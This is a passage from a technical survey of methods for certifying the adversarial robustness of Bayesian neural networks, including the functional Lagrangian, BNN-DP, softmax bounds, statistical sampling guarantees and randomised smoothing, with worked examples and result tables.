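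In the test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The average lower bound for the true class stayed above 0.5 up to ε = 0.075 and was still above 0 at ε = 0.25. The average can exceed 0.5 even when most images have no certificate. For example, if 45% of the images had a bound of 1 and the rest had a bound of 0.1, the average would be 0.505. Each image took about 25 seconds on one processor core.

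They also ran a gradient-based attack 100 times on one digit image, and every probability it reached lay within the bounds. If the code overstated the mass, the bounds would be too narrow, and an attack might reach a probability outside them. But this test is weak, because it used only one image and an attack can miss the true minimum.

The digit network needed special training with a robust likelihood, which changes the training objective to account for the worst input near each training example. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) developed this likelihood in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*.

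In the published version by Wicker and colleagues, ordinary training gave only low bounds on P_safe for three kinds of VI posterior on digits, even at ε = 0.001, while the robust likelihood still gave useful bounds at ε = 0.1. Depth lowered the bounds more than width did. With ordinary training, all the one-layer networks had bounds above 0.7, but deeper networks had much lower ones. With the robust likelihood, the bounds began to fall only for wide networks with three layers.

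The published version also covers collision avoidance, using a single network with 125 hidden neurons. With VI and the robust likelihood, one box was enough to give an average lower bound of 0.8 on P_safe. By the mass formula, such a box must extend at least 3.75 standard deviations from the mean. The HMC posterior needed many more samples, because each sample covers only a small, fixed share of the posterior.

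### Certificates for X-rays and traffic signs

The preprint's certificates for two-class traffic signs came from a network trained with the robust likelihood, which had an accuracy of 72%. Ordinary training raised the accuracy to 98%, but the method then could not certify any of the images tested. Wicker and colleagues say the robust network's accuracy is too low for deployment.

The published version reports a three-class traffic-sign network that was also trained with the robust likelihood and reached 96% accuracy. Its guarantees extend only to about ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the neighbourhood contains no other 8-bit image. The preprint's radius of 2/255 is nearly eight times as large.

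The published version also reports tests on chest X-rays, labelled healthy or pneumonia. The images come in several resolutions, from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 pixels, so the tests show how the number of inputs affects the bounds. The network had four layers, two of them convolutional, and again used the robust likelihood. The lower bounds fell sharply as the resolution rose, because more inputs, each with its own range, feed into the first layers. They were still non-trivial at 128 × 128, or 16,384 pixels.

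Wicker and colleagues also tried to certify that the X-ray network's predictions for pictures of digits and clothing stay uncertain, meaning that neither class gets a probability above 0.8. For very small ε, they obtained more certificates for digits than for clothing. At 224 × 224 pixels, they obtained no useful certificates for either.

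## Guaranteed bounds from duality and layer-by-layer averaging

The method of Wicker and colleagues works poorly with VI posteriors because a box of weights has to cover thousands of weights at once. Two other methods work through the network one layer at a time. Both assume that the random weights of different layers are independent, as they are in most forms of VI. A layer's activations (the outputs of its neurons) then depend on earlier layers only through the activations of the layer immediately before it.

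### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada and colleagues write verification as a maximisation problem with one constraint per layer. Let p_k be the distribution of the activations after layer k, and let π_k(y | x) be the probability density of the next layer's activations y when the current ones are x. The constraint that links the two layers is

p_{k+1}(y) = ∫ π_k(y | x) p_k(x) dx.

The quantity to maximise over T is E[c(x_K)], the average of a score c over the distribution of the logits x_K. For the robustness condition given earlier, c is a rival class's softmax probability minus the true class's, and the maximum must be at most zero for every rival.

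Lagrangian duality is a standard way to bound such a maximum. It replaces each constraint with a penalty for breaking it, at a rate called a multiplier. The constraint above must hold for every possible y, so it needs a separate multiplier for each y. These multipliers form a function λ_{k+1}(y), so the method is called the functional Lagrangian.

A short argument shows why the bound is valid. For any input and any functions λ₁, …, λ_K,

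E[c(x_K)] = E[λ₁(x₁)] + E[λ₂(x₂) − λ₁(x₁)] + … + E[c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)],

because each function appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An average never exceeds the largest of the values that go into it. The maximum over T is therefore at most the sum of these terms:

- the maximum over x₀ in T of E[λ₁(x₁) | x₀]
- for each k from 1 to K − 1, the maximum over x_k of E[λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) | x_k] − λ_k(x_k)
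- the maximum over x_K of c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)

Any choice of functions gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one. Each maximum involves a single step of the network, so a computer can find them separately.

The best choice is λ_K = c, with each earlier λ_k(x) equal to the expected final score when layer k has activations x. Every term except the first is then zero, and the first is the exact maximum. Computing these functions is as hard as the original problem, so Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear multipliers, whose averages depend only on the mean weights. They adjust the coefficients by gradient descent. The intermediate maximisations can be approximate, but the final one must give an exact value or a guaranteed upper bound. For the softmax, the last step takes time proportional to 3ᵈ, where d is the number of classes. With ten digit classes, 3ᵈ is 59,049.

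In the paper's example, a random input X₀ has mean 0 and variance 1 and lies between −1 and 1. The output X₁ follows a Gaussian centred at X₀² with variance 1, truncated to between 0 and 1. The goal is an upper bound on the average of exp(−X₁). Since X₁ can be 0, its range alone gives a bound of 1. With a linear multiplier, the paper's method lowers the bound to about 0.37.

That figure is too low. The calculation uses X₀² as the mean of X₁, but truncating a Gaussian changes its mean. An input with these properties is always −1 or 1, so X₀² is 1, while the mean of X₁ is 0.54. With the correct mean, a linear multiplier gives a bound of 0.66, and the true average is 0.61. The error does not affect the theorem, and the corrected bound is still much better than 1.

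Berrada and colleagues tested the method on handwritten-digit BNNs from Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper. They compared it with linear bound propagation on the first 500 test images of MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | ε | Certified by bound propagation | Certified by functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
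| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

Bound propagation took about 17 seconds, and the functional Lagrangian added almost nine minutes.

They also certified how well a model's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The measure is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one that an attacker has altered. For three convolutional dropout networks, bound propagation guaranteed 0%, while the functional Lagrangian guaranteed 26% to 30%. Attacks showed the true values were at most 61% to 67%.

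Nonlinear multipliers can raise the guaranteed value much more than linear ones. In a test with random noise on the input of an ordinary network, linear multipliers raised it only from 5.4% to 5.6%. Adding an exponential term, which captures more than the mean of the noise distribution, raised it to 23.2%.

### Cutting off the weights

The functional Lagrangian needs a limited range of activations at every layer, because the maxima in the bound could otherwise be infinite. Gaussian weights can take any value, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations from its mean.

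Adams and colleagues object that this discards most of the posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons each, only 0.1% of the posterior has every weight within three standard deviations of its mean. The mass formula for boxes gives the same figure if the network has one or two inputs, since it then has about 2,500 weights and 0.9973²⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.001. For the digit network with 512 neurons and 407,050 weights, the share is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸.

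The 74.6% is therefore guaranteed only for a BNN with truncated Gaussian weights, which a user could deploy by redrawing any weight that falls outside the limits. The certificate does not cover the original BNN, although the two models may well make similar predictions, because truncation leaves each weight's mean unchanged and reduces its standard deviation by only 1.3%.

A wider cut-off largely removes the problem for classifiers. Truncating at five standard deviations keeps 79% of the posterior for the network with 512 neurons, and we can assume the worst about the other 21%, as in the method based on weight boxes. If the true class leads every rival by at least 0.27 on average in the truncated model, it also leads in the full one. As before, this does not work for the mean in regression.

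### Averaging backwards through the network

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, covers the whole Gaussian posterior. It puts bounds on the functions that would be the best multipliers in the functional Lagrangian. Let V_k(z) be the expected final output when the neurons of layer k output z. If W_k contains the random weights after layer k, then

V_K(z) = E[h(W_K z)]

V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(ReLU(W_{k−1} z))],

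where h is the softmax for classification and leaves the output unchanged for regression. (Biases count as weights on a constant input of 1.) The last function, V₀(x), is the average output at the input x. Solving a problem backwards in stages like this is called dynamic programming, which is where the "DP" comes from.

Each stage averages over the weights of only one layer. Averaging preserves inequalities, so an upper bound on V_k gives an upper bound on V_{k−1}. The algorithm can therefore replace each function with simpler upper and lower bounds and still end with valid bounds on V₀.

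For fixed z, the input to a neuron is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the average output of the ReLU is

g(μ, σ) = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability and φ is its density. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the average is 0.40. If one instead tracks the range of an input within three standard deviations of its mean, the output can be anything from 0 to 3.

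For a regression network with one hidden layer, the formula gives the Bayes decision under squared loss exactly. The decision is the mean output bias plus the sum of the neurons' average outputs, each multiplied by the neuron's mean outgoing weight. No integral remains, and the only difficulty is the search over T.

For that search, BNN-DP encloses g between linear functions. Because g is convex, any tangent is a lower bound, and a line through its values at the two ends of a range is an upper bound within that range. If σ is 1 and μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the tangent at μ = 0 is 0.40 + 0.5μ and the line through the ends is 0.45 + 0.5μ, so the average output is known to within 0.05. In a real network σ also varies with the input, and the upper bound is a plane over all possible pairs of μ and σ.

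### Partitions, tails and the softmax

With two or more hidden layers, the algorithm has to average a curved function V_k over unbounded Gaussian values. A single linear function cannot bound V_k tightly over the whole range, so BNN-DP divides the possible values of each layer into regions and uses a different linear bound in each. Averaging these bounds requires the probability of each region and its contribution to the average ReLU output. There are formulas for both when the regions are boxes.

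For a layer of 64 neurons, a single box that extends 3.78 standard deviations in each direction contains 99% of the probability. Unlike the boxes of weights, this box is measured in standard deviations of the neurons' inputs, in which independent weight errors have already mostly cancelled. In the earlier example of a neuron with 100 inputs, the sum had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a margin of 3.78 standard deviations allows it to move by 0.38, while the box of weights allowed it to move by 4.73.

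The regions outside the main box extend to infinity, but their contribution is finite because a Gaussian tail shrinks faster than a linear function grows. For a neuron input with mean m and standard deviation σ, Adams and colleagues limit the tail's contribution to the average output to

max(m, 0)/2 + σ/√(2π).

This limit can be very loose. For a standard Gaussian, the tail beyond 3 contributes 0.004, while the limit is 0.40. The paper also states the limit for tails that start anywhere, but it can fail when m is positive and the tail starts below the mean. If m = 2, σ = 1 and the tail starts at 0, the contribution is 2.0, but the formula gives only 1.4.

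The final softmax needs its own bound. BNN-DP divides the possible logits into boxes, takes the lowest and highest softmax probability in each, and weights them by the probability of the box. In the earlier example, the logits of the two classes lie between 1 and 2 and between −1 and 0.5. Inside this box, the first class has a probability of at least 0.62. If the logits fall in the box with probability P for every input in T, the first class's average is at least 0.62P, and the second's is at most 0.38P + (1 − P). The first class is therefore certain to be the Bayes decision when P exceeds about 0.81. For ten digits, the box has only ten dimensions, however many weights the network has.

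The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons if the number of regions stays fixed. Dividing every neuron's range would make it grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Adams and colleagues divide only the ranges of the few neurons that matter most, and almost all their experiments needed just two regions per hidden layer.

When the posterior has correlations between layers, they suggest dividing up the correlated weights too, which would bring back some of the difficulties of weight boxes.

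### How the two methods compare

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the functional Lagrangian, truncated at three and at five standard deviations. For regression they measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the prediction, averaged over 100 test points. The datasets were noisy samples of a two-dimensional sine function and measurements from a simulated robot arm. Some of the results were:

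| Data | Hidden layers × neurons | ε | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian, 5 s.d. | Functional Lagrangian, 3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Sine | 2 × 64 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 718 | 101 |
| Sine | 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 2,882 |
| Robot arm | 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Robot arm | 2 × 128 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 1,460 | 421 |
| Robot arm | 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 | 21,877,545 |

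The reported improvement is one to four orders of magnitude, with similar computing times for both methods. With one hidden layer, the gap for BNN-DP stayed near 0.04 whether the layer had 64 neurons or 512. But gaps of 14 and 69.5 are far too wide to be useful for such data, so neither method gave a practical guarantee for the largest networks.

The older method may be able to give tighter bounds than this comparison shows. For the largest robot-arm network, its bounds were looser with a cut-off of three standard deviations than with five. The narrower cut-off leaves fewer networks to cover, which cannot make the best bound worse, so the search for multipliers had probably not converged.

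The classification experiments measured the largest ε, or radius, for which each method could certify the decision. BNN-DP certified a larger average radius for all 16 fully connected networks, on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, its average radius was 0.0150, compared with 0.0102 for the functional Lagrangian at three standard deviations. With three hidden layers of that size, the radii were 0.0032 and 0.0016. BNN-DP was also much faster, because its interval bound on the softmax avoids the functional Lagrangian's slow last step.

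The order reversed for networks with convolutional layers:

| Data | Convolutional layers | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian, 5 s.d. | Time for BNN-DP | Time for functional Lagrangian, 5 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 3.7 s | 545.5 s |
| Fashion MNIST | 2 | 0.00061 | 0.00109 | 3.7 s | 545.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 1.8 s | 250.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 1.8 s | 250.7 s |

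The times are averages for each dataset. Adams and colleagues call the older method's advantage slight and attribute it to the truncated method covering a smaller share of the posterior in larger networks. That explanation does not fit the results at five standard deviations, where the cut-off includes 95% of the posterior for the first network's roughly 80,000 Gaussian weights. Looser bounds in BNN-DP are probably at least part of the reason for the advantage.

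### Certificates for a finite list of networks

An HMC posterior is a finite list of ordinary networks, so certifying it does not require handling tails or truncation. But if each network is verified separately and the results are averaged, each network can again have a different worst-case input.

Linear bounds avoid this if they are averaged before searching for the worst input. Suppose that x ranges over T from −1 to 1, and that two equally probable networks give the true class a lead of at least 0.2 + 0.5x and 0.2 − 0.5x. Each bound falls to −0.3 at one end of T, so averaging the two minima gives −0.3, which doesn't prove that the decision is robust. Averaging the bounds first gives 0.2 for every x, which does prove it.

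Adams and colleagues note that BNN-DP can handle HMC and dropout by putting linear bounds on a weighted average of networks at each layer. For classification, the softmax makes each network's probabilities a curved function of its logits, so the quality of the bound depends on how closely one can enclose that curve.

Wei, Wu and colleagues derive convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on the softmax in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023). These shapes let a standard solver find the worst case of the bounded problem without getting stuck in a local minimum. One pair of bounds comes from treating the softmax as the reciprocal of a sum of exponentials, and a second comes from first taking its logarithm.

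For two classes, the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the logit of class 2 minus that of class 1. If d can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the bounds at d = 0, where the true probability is 0.5, are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest value over the whole range | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
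| Logarithm | 0.32 | 0.67 |

At this point, the earlier linear upper bound is worse than using the highest value in the range. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithm gives the tighter upper bound for any number of classes. For the lower bound, they prove this only for two classes, and with more classes the reciprocal is sometimes better.

They applied the bounds to deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of networks trained separately from different random starting points, with five networks in each ensemble. They bounded the worst score within an ℓ∞ ball, using the true label, but did not check the decision itself. The scores were the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, and the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the class probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). The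 optimisation uses the same input for all five networks, rather than a separate worst-case input for each.

For the first 100 MNIST test images, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.105 on unchanged images. At ε = 2/256, the logarithm-based bounds limited it to at most 0.251, and the earlier linear bounds to at most 0.265. The average Brier score was 0.048 on unchanged images, and the corresponding limits were 0.131 and 0.138. The logarithm-based bounds took 92 seconds per image to compute, compared with 11 for the linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, the average negative log-likelihood was 1.538 on unchanged images, and the best bound at the same ε was 2.014.

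These scores can also be used to check the decision. The true class has a probability above one half whenever the negative log-likelihood is below ln 2, or 0.693. The score is never negative, so if the 100 bounds average 0.251, at most 36 of them can be 0.693 or more. The ensemble's decision is therefore correct throughout the ball for at least 64 of the images. At ε = 4/256 the average bound was 0.690, and the same argument guarantees a correct decision for almost none of the images.

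### Newer ways to bound the predictive distribution

For BNNs with Gaussian weights, BNN-DP still appears to give the tightest guaranteed bounds on the Bayes decision over a whole set of inputs, both in regression and in fully connected classifiers. Most work since 2024 bounds other quantities. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, BNN-DP's MNIST certificates cover changes of almost four brightness steps for networks with one hidden layer and less than one step for networks with three.

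*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that approximates the network's whole output distribution with a guaranteed bound on the error. After the first layer of random weights, the distribution is Gaussian. The algorithm replaces it with a finite set of points, each with a probability, and passes each point through the activation function exactly. The next layer's random weights turn each point into a Gaussian, giving a mixture of Gaussians. The algorithm merges similar components to keep the mixture small, and repeats these steps for each layer.

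The 2-Wasserstein distance measures the error. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The means of the two distributions differ by at most this distance, so in regression it also bounds the error in the Bayes decision. At each layer, the algorithm adds the error from replacing and merging distributions, then multiplies the total by an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch distances.

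These limits can greatly overstate the error. For example, if the algorithm replaces a standard Gaussian with the two points −0.80 and 0.80, each with probability one half, the distance between the two distributions is 0.60. But after a ReLU, both distributions have the same average, 0.40.

The experiments show the same pattern. The errors in the table are relative to the typical size of the network's output, averaged over 100 test points:

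| Network | Error estimated from samples | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, 2 × 128 | 0.0013 | 0.449 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers with fixed weights, then 2 × 128 | 0.049 | 2.36 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers with dropout, then 1 × 32 | 0.275 | 180 |

A limit above 1 allows an error larger than the output. Adams and colleagues prove that the algorithm can make the limit as small as one likes by using enough points, and in their tests the limit fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of points. The algorithm took a few tenths of a second per test input.

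The guarantee applies only to a finite set of inputs that the user chooses in advance, so it does not certify a neighbourhood. Adding inputs raises the limit, in proportion to their number when the outputs are weakly correlated. The method can give a reliable value for the decision at the original input, but extending it to all of T would require a Lipschitz constant, as with any grid of points.

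Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, bound the result of applying a non-linear function to any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of a known one. The set of distributions within that distance of x* includes every fixed input that close to x*, so the idea could in principle cover a neighbourhood. They apply it to systems that change over time, such as a simulated car, and not to the decisions of a BNN. *discretize_distributions* (2025) is a Python tool for the step that replaces a mixture of Gaussians with points, with guaranteed error limits.

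Other recent bounds treat the input as random. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the cumulative distribution of a network's output when its input is noisy and its weights are fixed. The bounds converge to the true distribution as the resolution increases. They can be used to estimate how often noise would cause an error, but decision robustness fails if the prediction is not optimal for even one input in the neighbourhood, and a rare input of that kind would hardly change the bounds.

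Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample both inputs and weights, and report tighter bounds than BNN-DP on complex tasks. Their method can also bound the average of the worst 25% of outcomes, or any other share, instead of the overall average. But the guarantees hold only with a chosen level of confidence and for inputs drawn from a given distribution, so they do not rule out a bad input somewhere in T.

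## Statistical estimates from sampled networks and sampled inputs

Sampling from a BNN only requires running or verifying ordinary networks, so it works on models too large for the bounds described so far. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated confidence, and its meaning depends on whether the tester samples networks from the posterior, inputs from T, or random noise that is added to the input and averaged over.

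### Verifying a sample of networks

A network drawn from the posterior has fixed weights, so a verifier for ordinary networks can decide whether it is safe throughout T. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) repeat this check for many draws in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. The share of safe networks estimates probabilistic robustness, P_safe. By Hoeffding's inequality (called a Chernoff bound in the paper), 738 independent draws are enough to estimate P_safe within 0.05 at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network or the number of inputs.

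Verifying each sampled network is slow, so Cardelli and colleagues stop sampling early when they can. If P_safe is close to 0 or 1, the results vary little, and a bound by Pascal Massart requires fewer networks than Hoeffding's inequality. Massart's bound depends on P_safe, which is unknown, so the algorithm computes a confidence interval for P_safe after each network and puts the end of the interval nearest to one half into the bound. It stops when it has enough networks by either Massart's bound or Hoeffding's inequality. For an error of 0.075 at 92.5% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 networks. Massart's bound requires only 171 if the interval lies entirely below 0.1, and 181 if it lies entirely above 0.9.

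An ordinary 95% interval recomputed after every draw will miss the true value at some point in more than 5% of runs. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so a user can check it as often as desired. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, use one to decide how many networks to average at a single input. They stop when the lower bound for one class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the rule used 48.6 networks per image on average and left about 10% of images unresolved after 200 networks. A confidence sequence could also make early stopping valid for P_safe.

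### How the posteriors compared

Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, VI and dropout on networks with similar accuracy. In the test that used a verifier, they varied only one small feature in each of two images of the digits 1 and 7, because the verifier could not handle all the pixels. A network passed if no input in the neighbourhood T changed its softmax output by more than δ. As T grew or δ shrank, the estimated share of passing networks fell gradually for HMC and VI but dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 for dropout, because the dropout networks behaved almost like a single network. They suggest that dropout underestimates the model's uncertainty. If all the networks fail at the same inputs, averaging them cannot make the decision robust.

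For the full digit dataset and for two classes of traffic signs, they attacked each sampled network instead of verifying it. An attack can miss a bad input, so these estimates may overstate robustness. On 50 digit images, dropout did well against weak attacks and HMC did relatively better against strong ones. On traffic signs, HMC was the most robust in every test but sometimes less accurate than the other two methods.

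The methods ranked differently in a driving simulator. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) used the same sample-size rule to estimate how often a BNN would steer a car safely through a roundabout. It simulated whole drives in several kinds of weather, so its estimates apply to random conditions, not to every input in a set. The estimated probability of a safe drive was 0.91 for VI, 0.77 for HMC and 0.58 for dropout, each within 0.05. Dropout had a perfect score in the weather it was trained on but failed in the rain. HMC's steering varied more, which took the car out of its lane more often.

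Michelmore and colleagues also sampled networks for each camera image and measured the share whose output was close to the chosen steering angle. Slowing or stopping the car when the networks' outputs disagreed raised the estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90 on a road with an unfamiliar obstacle.

### From sampled networks to the decision

The same draws can also certify the Bayes decision if the verifier returns a number instead of a pass or fail. For each sampled network w, let m(w) be a lower bound on the true class's probability over all of T. At any x in T, the predictive probability is at least the posterior average of m(w), and Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower confidence limit for that average. With 738 networks, the limit at 95% confidence is the sample average minus 0.045. If the sample average is 0.60, the limit is 0.555, so the true class has a predictive probability above one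 half throughout T and the decision is robust under 0-1 loss.

With many classes, m(w) can instead be the smallest difference between the probability of the true class and the highest probability of any other class. This difference ranges from −1 to 1, so the margin doubles to 0.09.

More samples make the estimate more precise but do not remove the looseness from choosing a worst input for each network separately. Averaging the sampled networks before searching for the worst input avoids this looseness, but that input then depends on the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to an input chosen before sampling. To cover a grid of inputs, one can divide the allowed error probability by the number of grid points, so the number of networks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. For the earlier grid of 2⁷⁸⁴ points, about 110,000 networks are enough to estimate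 a class probability within 0.05 at every point simultaneously, with 95% confidence. However, evaluating their average at that many points is infeasible.

### Testing random inputs

A simpler test draws random inputs from T and checks the decision at each. If n independent inputs produce no failure, the failing share of T is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, because a larger share would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests. For a million inputs without a failure, this bound is about three in a million. For a BNN, each check requires averaging over a fixed list of networks.

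A failing input may exist even if random tests find none. Suppose a model fails whenever 40 particular pixels are all in the upper half of their ranges. Uniform random noise puts them all there with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure. An attacker can cause it just by brightening those 40 pixels. Cardelli and colleagues give this as a reason for verifying each network over the whole of T.

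The literature on random perturbations also uses the term "probabilistic robustness", but for the probability that one fixed network stays correct when its input is randomly perturbed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for 229 ordinary networks on seven datasets in *PRBench*. The table gives results for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The noise was uniform with a radius of 0.03, and the noise column counts only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added.

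| Training | Accuracy on original images | Correct under random noise | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| With attacked images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The first two networks handle almost all random noise correctly, yet the attack defeats them on every image.

The result also depends on the noise distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the distribution in a permitted set that causes the most errors. It proves that the resulting score lies between the score under attack and the score under any single distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one perturbation, the resulting score equals the score under attack.

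In practice, they train a mixture of Gaussians to cause errors. Of the images that a CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, 97.21% were still classified correctly under uniform noise of radius 16/255, 76.29% under the learned noise, and none under the strongest attack at that radius. They describe their estimate as conservative, but training may not find the worst distribution, as happened in one of their comparisons, and the estimate is then too high. Noise that can adapt to the image and its label should be at least as harmful as noise that ignores them, yet it left 76.27% of images correctly classified, against 73.25% for the noise that ignored them.

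When failures are very rare, plain sampling takes too many inputs, but multilevel splitting can estimate their probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if a model's lead shrinks through six successive levels, each reached with probability 0.1 given the previous one, failure has a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples per level can estimate it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, chose not to use an estimator of this kind because it seemed to have no formal confidence guarantee. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead uses branch and bound, splitting on the values that enter individual neurons, to check whether a network keeps a required margin with a set probability under Gaussian noise. Its confidence exceeds 99.99% on nearly all the test problems.

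### Averaging over input noise

Randomised smoothing turns random tests into a guarantee for every input in a ball by changing the model. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f is most likely to choose for the noisy input. If that class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, then g outputs the same class at every input within Euclidean distance

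R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof identifies the classifier that loses the most probability when the input moves by δ, among all those that choose class A with probability p_A at x. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Moving the centre of the noise towards that boundary lowers the probability of class A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The radius is the best possible if one knows only p_A and p_B.

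The theorem allows f to be random, so a user can draw a new network from the posterior for each noisy copy of the input. But a majority vote over the classes these networks choose can differ from the Bayes decision. Averaging the networks' probabilities instead can keep the result closer to the Bayes decision. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result that covers this case. If p̄(x) is the average of a number between 0 and 1 over the noise, Φ⁻¹(p̄(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ.

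Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 and that 100,000 noisy copies of the input, each passed through its own randomly sampled network, give class 1 an average probability of 0.906. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is at least 0.900 with 99.9% confidence. If so, it stays above one half for every input within a radius of 0.32. If unequal losses raise the decision threshold to 0.75, the radius falls to 0.15. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar et al., 2020) certifies larger radii for such thresholds by using the whole distribution of the scores instead of only their average.

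Smoothing works on networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images within a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Because the radius is Euclidean, if every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image can change at once, the guarantee covers changes of only about a third of a brightness step to each pixel.

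The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is 3.8σ, and doubling it would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Averaging 30 networks for every copy would multiply that by 30, but drawing one network per copy would not. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), confidence sequences cut the average number of samples needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is robust at radius 0.5 from 1,976 to 531. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with formulas and reports needing nearly ten times less computation.

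### Why the certificate belongs to the smoothed model

Suppose a BNN with one input predicts class 1 within 0.1 of x* and class 0 everywhere else. With σ = 1, the noisy input falls outside that interval 92% of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts class 0 at x*, with a certified radius of 1.4. The original Bayes decision at x* is class 1, and it changes to class 0 at inputs more than 0.1 away. Smoothing does not change the predictions of a linear classifier, but it can change those of a neural network, which can have many such narrow regions.

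To benefit from the certificate, a user has to deploy the smoothed model and sample noise for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier returned no prediction for 12% of images with 100 samples per prediction, and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also move an input close to a tie between classes, so that the system often returns no prediction.

In regression, smoothing usually averages the outputs, which can give a useless prediction when there are several good options. Michelmore and colleagues describe a car that could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The two steering angles are equally likely, so the Bayes decision under squared loss is their mean, which steers the car into the obstacle.

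Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, keep such options separate. They sample noise and weights together, group the outputs into clusters, discard the extremes within each cluster and average the rest. The smoothed model outputs one cluster's average, chosen with probability proportional to the cluster's size. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this output falls in a chosen set of boxes, for every input within a given distance of x.

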